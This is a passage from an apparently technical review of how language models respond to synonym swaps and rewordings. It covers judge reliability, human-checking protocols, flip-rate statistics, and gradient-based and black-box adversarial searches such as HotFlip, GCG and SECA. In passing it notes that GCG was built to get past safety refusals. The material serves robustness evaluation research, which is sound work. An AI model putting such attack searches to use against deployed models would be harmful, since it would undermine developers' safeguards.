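Liang and colleagues compared the checker's decisions with those of two annotators who had studied science or engineering and could look things up. The checker passed every pair that either annotator accepted. Its precision, the share of passed pairs that the annotator also accepted, was 0.77 against one annotator and 0.68 against the other. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker passed 31 and the annotators accepted 24 and 21. With so few pairs, even the higher precision could plausibly be between about 0.60 and 0.89.

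Liang and colleagues consider this agreement good enough to rely on the checker. But a filter's precision matters more than its overall agreement, because whatever it wrongly passes ends up in the results. According to the human comparison, a quarter to a third of the pairs the checker passed were not equivalent. Liang and colleagues also report an equivalence error of 0.00 for SECA's final prompts, but that result was almost guaranteed because the same checker had already screened those prompts.

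A judge's decision can also depend on the wording of the text it judges. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, grade students' answers to science questions. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms made the grades less reliable than typos or scanning errors did. Some of the lower grades may have been deserved, since Deng and colleagues found that a substitution could change an answer's meaning or break its grammar.

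Running the judge repeatedly removes some of its random errors. Deng and colleagues had the judge grade each answer as correct or incorrect ten times. Requiring all ten grades to match, instead of six, raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% and left 14.4% of the answers for people to grade. The modest gain suggests that most of the judge's errors were consistent, and repetition can't remove those.

Romanou and colleagues report much better results for the altered questions in Brittlebench. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted function words, merged words or split words, and found that all but five (99.8%) had kept the information needed for the answer. In those five, the change affected words or symbols that expressed the logic of the question, such as a split in "greater than". Three experts also checked 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and type of change, or 840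 in all, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94.0% of the time.

The 99.8% figure comes from the judge, and the experts were probably stricter. The judge found almost no failures but disagreed with the experts on 6% of the questions, so the experts must have found failures in about 6%, assuming the two samples were alike. The study also used a looser standard than semantic equivalence, since a change passed if the correct answer stayed the same and the question remained answerable. None of the four types of change replaces a word with a synonym, so the result doesn't show whether synonym tests preserve meaning.

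GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in Brittlebench and was also one of the judges. Three human experts confirmed that the quality was high, giving 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 98% of their ratings. But GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.447 with theirs, so GPT-4o was not very good at telling better paraphrases from worse ones.

### What human readers found

*Is BERT Really Robust?* and other early attack papers included some human ratings, but independent checks were less favourable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks fooled their target classifiers, but that the altered text was often unnatural and often no longer fitted its original label.

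Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark from the output of many attacks and used readers to filter it. Five people labelled each altered text, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them gave it the original label. TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after all the filtering.

The paper's summary puts the share of adversarial examples that changed the meaning or misled the readers at around 90%, but its own breakdown suggests a lower share. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, because they failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words. Failing to fool another model is not evidence that the meaning changed. Of the remaining examples, 30% to 40% were removed because the readers disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Roughly a third to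 a half of the examples people read were therefore kept. That share is a better guide to how often such attacks kept the correct answer, though only for texts with few changed words.

Passing this filter doesn't guarantee equivalence either. One question in the benchmark replaces "influenced" with "infected", asking which people you have never met "have infected your life the most". Readers who had to decide whether it duplicated another question about influence could evidently guess what the writer meant.

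Xu and colleagues collected ratings for three attacks on 100 sentences from each of two datasets, with two readers per sentence:

| Inputs | Attack | Original label kept | Similarity (1 to 5) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items | TextFooler | 80% | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| News items | CLARE | 82% | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| News items | SP-Attack | 87% | 3.47 | 3.39 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 69% | 3.93 | 3.47 |
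| Film reviews | CLARE | 83% | 3.96 | 3.41 |
| Film reviews | SP-Attack | 93% | 4.02 | 3.48 |

The word changes seem to have preserved the correct label more often than the meaning. On news items, readers still chose the correct label 80% to 87% of the time, but the similarity ratings were about halfway between "not sure" and "agree". These results can differ because a story that loses or changes a detail can still be business news.

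These percentages may be somewhat too high. The readers were shown a label and asked whether they agreed with it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen a label themselves. Similarity ratings also tend to be generous, since Morris and colleagues found that people call sentences with mostly the same words similar even if the meanings differ. On the other hand, people don't always agree with the label of an unaltered sentence, so even an attack that kept the meaning perfectly might score below 100%.

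### From a success rate to a range

A validity rate makes it possible to correct a reported success rate. Suppose a model answers 400 inputs correctly, and a search that tries one substitute at a time changes its answer on 240 of them, a success rate of 60%. Readers check 100 of the successes, chosen at random, and accept 75. The validity rate is 75%, and the share of inputs with a confirmed adversarial version is

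60% × 0.75 = 45%

The 45% rate is a lower bound. The search stopped at the first substitute that changed the answer, so it might have found valid substitutes for some of the rejected cases if it had continued. If it had found one for every rejected case, the true rate for this search would be 60%.

Estimating the validity rate from a sample of readers' decisions adds uncertainty. If readers accept 75 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 82%, which moves the lower end to about 40%.

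Readers also make mistakes, and a tester can estimate how often by mixing in texts whose status is known. Let a be the share of successes that readers accept, c the share of unaltered texts they accept, and b the share they accept of texts that the tester has deliberately altered in meaning. The corrected validity rate is

v = (a − b) / (c − b)

With a = 0.75, b = 0.05 and c = 0.95, v is 0.70/0.90, or about 78%, and the lower end rises from 45% to 47%. The correction assumes that readers treat good substitutes like unaltered texts and bad ones like planted changes. Real errors are often subtler than planted ones, so v may still be too high.

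Continuing the search is the best way to narrow the range. The tester bans each rejected substitute, searches again on the same input and shows any new success to the readers. If this finds a valid substitute for 10 of the 25 rejected cases, the confirmed rate rises to 60% × 0.85, or 51%.

The correction changes the order of two attacks in the results of Xu and colleagues. On news items, CLARE had a success rate of 84.4% and SP-Attack 82.7%. Multiplying these rates by the shares that kept their label puts the lower ends of the corrected ranges at 69% for CLARE and 72% for SP-Attack. TextFooler's reported 72.4% on film reviews becomes a range of 50% to 72%. These ranges are rough because readers rated only sentences on which all three attacks had succeeded, which may not be typical.

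### A protocol for human checking

Automatic filters are still worth using to remove obvious failures cheaply. The validity rate should come from people, as follows:

1. Draw at least 200 successes at random, or take all of them if there are fewer. With a validity rate near 75%, 200 give a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and 100 give about 8. If the claim is about single words, sample only successes that changed one word.
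2. Mix in about 40 unaltered texts and 40 with a planted change of meaning, such as "dreadful" for "superb". The unaltered texts matter because readers see faults in them too. When Morris and colleagues asked people to spot computer-altered film reviews, they wrongly picked out 18.6% of the originals.
3. Assign three to five readers to each text, and test them first. Wang and colleagues required 17 correct answers on 20 practice items. Specialist questions need readers who can work out the answers.
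4. Show one version of the text by itself, without the original label or the model's output, and have the reader do the task. This tests whether the correct answer survived.
5. Ask for a fluency rating before the reader sees the other version.
6. Show both versions in random order and ask whether the difference between them changes the meaning. Don't ask how similar they are.
7. Count a success as valid only if most readers accept both the meaning and the answer. Report fluency separately, and give the validity rate under a stricter rule as well, such as four readers out of five.
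8. Measure agreement before discarding any disputed texts. Wang and colleagues' agreement score for TextFooler's film reviews rose from 0.20 to 0.49 after filtering, but the filter had removed the texts on which people disagreed.

The questions about meaning and about the correct answer have to be separate because either can change without the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Replacing "is" with "was" in "Ray Charles is legendary" changes the meaning but keeps the correct answer.

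Raw agreement can look impressive when readers accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which has nothing to do with the flip capability κ, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each accept 90% of the texts at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Observed agreement of 89% then gives a kappa of only 0.07/0.18, or 0.39. The readers in Xu and colleagues' study gave the same answer about the label for 83.3% of news items and 79.0% of film reviews. About four in five of their answers were "agree", so they would agree roughly 70% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.3 to 0.4. When kappa is that low, the tester should read the disputed texts, clarify the instructions and have new readers repeat the check.

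## Testing language models and reading the results

Tests of general-purpose models vary in how much effect they find from rewording. Kostić and colleagues found that substituting synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 percentage points. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.1 points when another model changed the vocabulary of exam questions. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) reports that changing names and number formats in arithmetic problems caused one small model to go from a right answer to a wrong one on 45% of them. Much of the variation comes from what the testers changed and how they measured the effect.

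Nearly all the figures below describe models released in 2025 or earlier, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers the newer GPT-5.4, but with typos instead of synonyms. Models from the second half of 2026 may depend on wording more or less than these figures suggest.

### Replacing words in exam questions and medical cases

Kostić and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replace words with synonyms. In a separate version, it kept the words but rearranged sentences, for instance from active to passive. They ran 23 models, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on both versions at temperature 0. Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD, whose questions have answers in an accompanying passage, and AMEGA, which has open questions about clinical cases and a maximum score of 50. The rank correlations compare the models' rankings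 before and after the change.

| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, syntax | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (overlap with the correct answer) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On SQuAD, the Llama model had to keep the answer phrase in the passage unchanged, but on MMLU it also reworded the answer options, and the loss was about twice as large. Damaged options like "Ladder of necessities" may explain part of that difference, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

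Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle, but some of the rank changes were among models with nearly equal scores. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym changes. Before the changes, the four models that overtook it had trailed it by at most 0.4 points on the study's measure of answer similarity.

The losses in Brittlebench were mostly smaller than those from word-by-word substitution. When GPT-4o reworded the vocabulary of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3 32B lost 0.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.8, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.7. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 4.8 points. Its loss varied a lot between benchmarks. For the most damaging of three paraphrase styles, the average was 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues suggest that questions paraphrased by a model may be easier to answer because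 they use more standard language. That could help explain the smaller losses.

Their headline figure, a fall of up to 21%, matches the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when they put quotation marks around the prompt, so it doesn't come from rewording.

Alkaeed (2026) warns in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice, but the evidence is weak. The study tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions, replacing medical terms with synonyms such as "pyrexia" for "fever". GPT-3.5's response rate fell from 99.2% to 96.1%, and Llama 3's from 99.4% to 96.2%. Each drop amounts to only about three questions. The paper also defines the response rate as the share of valid responses but elsewhere treats it as accuracy. One listed substitute for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the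 body, is "stethoscope", which is not a synonym. The AMEGA results are better evidence about medical tasks, and they show that synonyms lowered models' scores by an average of 1.25 points out of 50.

### Changed names and number formats

Han and colleagues made 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K. In about half of them they gave the characters new names, and in the rest they changed number formats, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". A new name leaves the correct answer alone but changes whom the problem is about, so only the number changes come close to semantic equivalence. The table shows how often a right answer became wrong, as a share of all pairs:

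| Model | New names | New number formats | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with other results on GSM8K. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded whole problems from it. Qwen2.5 7B answered 91.0% of the original problems correctly and 84.8% of all versions, so fewer than one in five of the rewordings can have turned a right answer wrong, whereas Han and colleagues report 39.6% for a much smaller edit to the numbers.

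Different prompts may account for some of the gap. The new number formats may also have changed how the models wrote their answers, causing the scoring program to misread some of them. Copied formatting can ruin a score. When Romanou and colleagues garbled words in programming tasks, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37% to 1%, largely because the model copied the garbled words into its code, which then didn't run. Until another team reproduces the 45% figure, it is weak evidence of how models handle arithmetic.

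Han and colleagues also looked for the source of the failures inside the models. For 60 failures per model, they took the internal representations from the successful run on the original problem and copied them into the failed run, one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of Llama 3's 60 failures, three of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. They then tried to repair failures by adding a fixed correction to the representations, which worked for 12.2% of Llama 3's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

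### Gains and losses can cancel

An accuracy score compares totals, so it misses changes in opposite directions. A rewording can turn some right answers wrong, which are losses, and some wrong answers right, which are gains:

net change = (gains − losses) / number of inputs

flip rate = (gains + losses) / number of inputs

Suppose a tester replaces one word in each of 1,000 questions, and also runs the unchanged questions a second time to measure noise:

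| Comparison | Losses | Gains | Net change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then synonym version | 80 | 60 | −2 points | 14% |
| Original, then original again | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% |

The synonyms lowered accuracy by 2 points, and 14% of the results changed. But 10% changed with no edit, so the synonyms raised the share of changed results by only about 4 percentage points.

The net change needs a test of its own. Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares losses with gains:

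(|losses − gains| − 1)² / (losses + gains)

In the example the statistic is 19²/140, or about 2.6, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A 2-point fall over 1,000 questions could therefore be due to chance when this many answers change.

Noise does more harm to an attack success rate, because the questions a model first answered correctly can produce losses but no gains.

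Published flip rates also count different things. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied up to 17 kinds of small change, from misspellings to dialect, to inputs from six tasks. Its "unrobustness" score counts gains in performance as well as losses, because a model that succeeds only after a rewording also depends on the wording.

| Measure | What counts | Share of |
|---|---|---|
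| Flip rate (Han and colleagues) | Losses | All pairs |
| Unrobustness (Otmakhova and colleagues) | Losses and gains | All pairs |
| Mismatch rate (Faghih and colleagues) | A result on the original wording that differs from the most common result across all versions | All questions |
| Attack success rate | Losses on any version tried | Questions first answered correctly |

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when results on individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and compared its result on the original wording with its most common result across all versions. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, but the two results differed on 13.9% of the questions.

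A model could also decline to answer, so not all of these differences are switches between right and wrong answers. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly with either method, so at least 20 of those 21.8 points must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Those switches might still matter to a user, but they aren't a loss of knowledge.

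*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had models make choices in short scenarios, such as one in which rain starts to fall on both a watercolor and a dog. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded the prompts, and the experimenters ran each of 262 rewordings four times. None of four models changed how often it made each choice by a statistically reliable amount. This result concerns net change, so flips in opposite directions could still have canceled out.

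### Average-case and worst-case results

Average-case accuracy is the share of right answers across all rewordings of all questions. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right under every rewording. The two can be far apart. If each of 20 rewordings independently has a 3% chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

The model would be right 97% of the time on average but would fail at least once on 46% of the questions.

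Failures aren't independent in practice. Hard questions may fail on many wordings, while easy ones fail on almost none. Rewordings also resemble each other, so ten versions that replace the same key term tend to fail together. Suppose a tenth of the questions fail on 25.5% of their rewordings, and the rest fail on 0.5%. The average failure rate is still 3%, but the share of questions with at least one failure is now about 19%. With the same average, that share could be as low as 3% if the same questions fail on every rewording, or as high as 60% if no question fails more than once. Testers have to measure the worst case directly because the average doesn't determine it.

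Random noise is much closer to independent across runs, so the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated runs much as it did in the first calculation. A test with 20 rewordings should therefore use 20 runs of the original prompt as its control rather than a single run.

Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K was 94.0% on the original wording and averaged 89.7% across all versions of the wording. On 15% of the problems, the result differed between versions.

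Faulty rewordings may have caused part of the average loss. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K, whether they had started at 63% or at 95%. If a few percent of the rewordings were faulty, every model would lose points on them, which would produce roughly this pattern. Human checks agreed with the study's filters on 92% to 98% of pairs, so that many could have been faulty.

Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as a tester adds rewordings, so testers should report how many they tried. A search that keeps the most damaging rewordings, as SECA's does, will usually find more failures than trying the same number of random ones. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, generated variants to cause errors in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only variants that the model judged equivalent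 to the original. Performance fell by 12.9% on the kind of data the models had trained on and by 23.7% on other data.

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues applied each of three paraphrase styles to every question and reported the style with the lowest average score as the "most damaging paraphrase". This doesn't measure the worst case for each question, because a model that failed on different questions under each style could show almost no loss. Claude Opus 4.5's loss of 0.4 points therefore doesn't show that the model would keep answering a question correctly if someone tried several wordings of it.

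The average result across wordings is more useful for a service whose users phrase their questions in ordinary ways. The worst result matters when someone can keep trying new wordings until one works.

### Whether larger models are more robust

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Larger models tended to lose less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). The researchers conclude that greater size can make a model more fragile on some tasks.

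The MMLU result may come from how they measured the loss. A model that is only guessing has nothing to lose, and guessing among MMLU's four options gives a score of about 25%. Dividing each model's loss by its score above 25% gives a different picture:

| Model | Original score | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
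| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

The largest models lost the least by this measure. The Mistral models followed the same pattern, while the Gemma models differed little by size.

Larger models also did better in other studies, at least up to a point. Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally more consistent. In FLUKE's arithmetic tests, the average unrobustness score fell from 10.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.2% for the 70B model, but was 5.5% for the 405B model. With about 100 inputs per kind of change, the difference between the two larger models could be due to chance. The evidence that size helps is therefore fairly good for small models but weak beyond about 70 billion parameters.

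### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might let them recover from an unusual wording. The results of Otmakhova and colleagues depend on the task. The table gives average unrobustness scores, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are the reasoning models:

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
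| Arithmetic | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 7.7% | 10.5% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Following instructions | 8.8% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| Labeling names of people, places and so on | 9.3% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

The averages include negations, many of which change the correct answer on purpose. The category closest to synonym replacement also contains broader terms, idioms and invented words. With those substitutions, GPT-5 scored 2.0% on arithmetic and 8.5% on labeling names, compared with 0% and 4.8% for Claude 3.5.

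Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust on some tasks, including labeling names, but random variation between runs could explain much of that result. On that task, DeepSeek R1 scored at least 8.2% under every kind of change and GPT-5 at least 6.3%, while Claude 3.5 scored as low as 1.7%. Random variation would raise all of a model's scores, including those for harmless edits. Rerunning the unaltered sentences would show how much of the difference it caused.

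Within a single model, written reasoning seems to raise accuracy more than it protects against edits. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without reasoning on questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces. The edits raised its error rate from 7.0% to 9.4% with reasoning and from 8.0% to 10.8% without, an increase of about a third in both cases. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, written steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 unaltered GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but one kind of typo then cut it to 70%.

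Rewording without typos lowered arithmetic scores less. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on 573 rewordings of 100 GSM8K problems and ran each unchanged problem three times for the baseline. The score for rewordings gives more weight to heavier edits. Scores fell from 98.0% to 96.5% for the reasoning model o4-mini, from 94.3% to 91.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 89.3% to 86.7% for GPT-4o mini, and from 72.3% to 68.5% for the small Phi-4 mini. The reasoning model lost the fewest points, but its loss corresponds to only about nine answers, too few to establish an advantage.

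Faghih and colleagues ran the best controlled comparison of reasoning, testing each of the six Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning. On average, reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, though many results still changed with the wording. Warning a model about an edit seems to help less. When Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 what kind of change each input contained, its robustness did not consistently improve, as one would expect if many of its flips were noise.

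## Comparing with gradient-based search

Most of the searches described so far run the model on every substitute they consider. Someone with white-box access can instead estimate each substitute's effect from the gradient and run the model only on the most promising ones. This saves a lot of computation when there are many possible substitutes. It is less clear whether gradient-based search finds more failures when the substitutes must keep the meaning.

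### How a gradient proposes a replacement

HotFlip scores a replacement by how much it should raise the loss J, a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The estimate is

change in J ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇J

This is the estimate for word swaps described earlier, where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens and ∇J is the gradient at the old one. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula in terms of vocabulary entries. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) give the equivalent embedding form above in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. More recently, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to a model's written reasoning to find token swaps that make the text less useful for training a copy of the model.

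When HotFlip changes several tokens, it recomputes the gradient after each change. A beam search that keeps b texts and makes r changes needs about b × r forward and backward passes, regardless of vocabulary size. Testing every possible token replacement directly would multiply that number by the text length and the vocabulary size.

An example with two-dimensional embeddings and invented numbers shows how the estimate can fail. Put "superb" at (0, 0), where the classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The loss is −log 0.90, or 0.105. Suppose that a word at (a, b) in the same place produces the loss

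J = 0.105 + 0.3a − 0.1a² + 0.2b

The gradient at "superb" is then (0.3, 0.2), and three candidates give these results:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated rise in J | Actual rise in J | Positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.83 |
| "splendid" | (1, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| "invoice" | (3, 1) | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The estimate for "invoice" implies that the probability of the positive label falls to 0.30, which would flip the label. The label actually stays positive, and "splendid" increases the loss more than "invoice" does. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly and ignores the term −0.1a², which grows with the square of the distance. The resulting error is 0.004 for "excellent", 0.1 for "splendid" and 0.9 for "invoice".

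The formula multiplies the gradient by the distance between embeddings, so it also tends to give the most extreme scores to distant tokens. An unrestricted search therefore tends to pick words for which the estimate is least reliable and the meaning is most likely to differ. Running the model on a shortlist catches the bad estimates, but it doesn't filter out words that change the meaning.

Michel and colleagues allowed each word to be replaced only by one of its ten nearest neighbours, which should help with both problems. They tested translation models. In the French sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted search replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), and the restricted search replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is no closer in meaning to "why".

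Ebrahimi and colleagues used stricter rules when they adapted HotFlip to whole words. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and function words could not be replaced. This version produced only 41 adversarial sentences, each with one or two changed words. In one of them, a scathing review called "Enigma" a "good" name for an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the predicted label.

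### Gradient-chosen tokens against random ones

Chan and colleagues measured how much more damage gradient-guided swaps do than random ones. They took 300 passages and six small models, and picked 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens from the whole vocabulary, ran the model with each, and kept the one that raised the negative log-likelihood most. The control put a random token in each position that the attack had changed. A higher score means the model predicted the text less well:

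| Model | 5% changed, gradient | 5% changed, random | 30% changed, gradient | 30% changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

GPT-2 scored 3.92 on the clean text, so at the 5% rate the gradient-guided tokens raised its score about 1.6 times as much as random ones did. The two kinds of token differed less in their effect on the models' output. Chan and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original by edit distance, as a share of the text's length. At the 5% rate this distance was 0.24 to 0.26 with gradient-guided tokens and 0.18 with random ones. At 30% it was 0.61 to 0.64 with gradient-guided tokens and 0.57 to 0.58 with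 random ones.

Much of the advantage seems to come from trying 50 tokens at each position rather than from the gradient. With a shortlist of one token, GPT-2's score at the 30% rate was 8.91, only 0.39 above the random control, whereas a shortlist of 50 gave 11.03. This comparison is rough because the attack kept only swaps that raised the score, so it probably left more positions unchanged when it had just one token to try. A better control would try 50 random tokens at each position and keep the most damaging one. The swaps also didn't have to preserve meaning, so these results don't show how well gradient-based search finds harmful synonyms.

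### SECA, a search without gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds tokens to a prompt and uses gradients to optimize them so that a chosen output becomes more likely. The added tokens are usually meaningless to a reader.

Liang and colleagues compared GCG with SECA, their method for rewording exam questions, which needs only the model's output probabilities. For a question x₀, SECA looks for a wording x that solves this problem:

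maximize log P(y* | x), where x is semantically equivalent to x₀ and reads coherently

Here y* is the letter of the wrong option that the model considers most likely. SECA treats anything its proposer writes as coherent, and searches as follows:

1. Start with a pool of three copies of the original question.
2. Have the proposer, GPT-4.1 Nano, write three rewordings of each question in the pool. Its instructions include the correct answer, which must not change. They also vary at random, asking for a "creative" version one time and a "nuanced" one the next, so that the rewordings differ.
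3. Run the target model on each rewording, and keep those that make y* more likely than the best wording so far.
4. Have the checker, GPT-4.1 Mini, compare these with the original question and reject any that are not equivalent.
5. Add the rest to the pool, keep the three wordings that make y* most likely, and return to step 2, for at most 30 rounds.

This allows up to 270 rewordings per question. The best wording can't get worse from one round to the next, because the pool keeps earlier versions. The checker is the more expensive model, but it runs only on rewordings that have already beaten the best one so far.

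Comparing every rewording with the original limits gradual drift, but doesn't always prevent it. In one published sequence, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" eventually became "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The new version leaves out that the plant is wild. This fits the human test described earlier, in which a quarter to a third of the pairs the checker passed were not equivalent.

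### SECA's results

Liang and colleagues selected 347 MMLU questions, from 16 subjects, on which every target model had given the correct option the highest probability. After the search, they sampled 30 answers to the final wording at temperature 1. They counted an attack as successful if at least one answer chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged false or unfaithful to the question.

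| Model | Unchanged question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

Allowing 30 answers per question inflates the success rate. The first column shows that Llama-3-3B failed at least once on nearly half of the questions with no edit, so results for a single answer show the effect of rewording more clearly. Averaged over the 16 subjects, SECA raised the single-answer success rate from about 4% to 23% for Llama-3-3B and from 0.4% to 17% for Qwen-2.5-7B. SECA also worked on commercial models whose gradients are unavailable. For GPT-4o mini, the average success rate within 30 answers rose from about 1% to 28%.

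Faulty rewordings probably don't explain all of this. If a third of SECA's successes against Qwen-2.5-7B came from questions whose meaning had changed, about 25% of the questions would still have a valid adversarial version, compared with 10.2% for the unchanged wording. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3-3B, where the same correction leaves about 54%, only slightly above the 48.2% for the unchanged wording. Faulty rewordings could also be more common among the successes than among all the pairs the checker passed.

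The study has no control that shows how much the search adds beyond ordinary rewording. Liang and colleagues could have provided one by sampling 30 answers to a randomly chosen accepted rewording of each question. They found that SECA's questions were longer and used more varied words than the originals in nearly all subjects, so greater length may account for some of the failures.

### Why GCG did worse than no attack

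Comparing SECA with unchanged questions is much more informative than comparing it with GCG. Adding meaningless tokens to a question lowered the probability of the wrong answer, and Liang and colleagues report that GCG's later steps could not raise it back to its original level. A search that kept the unchanged question as a fallback would have scored about 48% on Llama-3-3B instead of 6.3%. SECA has that fallback because its pool begins with the original question. GCG's low score therefore reflects where it started and what it returned more than the value of gradients.

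GCG was also designed for a different task, getting past safety refusals, where a prompt can succeed even if part of it is gibberish. It has no constraint on meaning, and the checker rejected 96% to 98% of its prompts as not equivalent to the original. Even a much higher success rate would have shown little about how models handle rewordings that keep the meaning.

The two methods also used different amounts of computation. GCG ran for 300 steps with up to 32 candidates each, or up to 9,600 altered prompts per question, while SECA tried at most 270. GCG therefore ran the target model more times, but SECA also used two other models to write and check its questions. Because GCG was slow, Liang and colleagues ran the comparison on "separate MMLU subsets of 218 samples" instead of all 347 questions. If "separate" means that each method had its own subset, the two methods did not attack the same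 questions.

Liang and colleagues chose GCG as their only baseline because they knew of no earlier method designed to find equivalent and coherent prompts. But other researchers had already built gradient-based searches with some constraints to preserve meaning, mostly for classifiers. Adapting one of these would have made the comparison a stronger test.

### Gradient searches that protect the meaning

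One such method comes from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their attack, GBDA, doesn't swap one token at a time. It keeps a probability for every vocabulary token at every position, and gives the model a blend of embeddings weighted by those probabilities. The blend can change smoothly, so the attack can improve it in small steps along the gradient. It then draws actual texts from the probabilities until one fools the model. The quantity it minimizes has three parts:

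total = adversarial loss + λ₁ × (improbability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

The loss has three parts. The first, the adversarial loss, reaches 0 when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a set margin. The second uses a separate language model to favour fluent text. The third compares the original and altered texts token by token, using embeddings that depend on the context.

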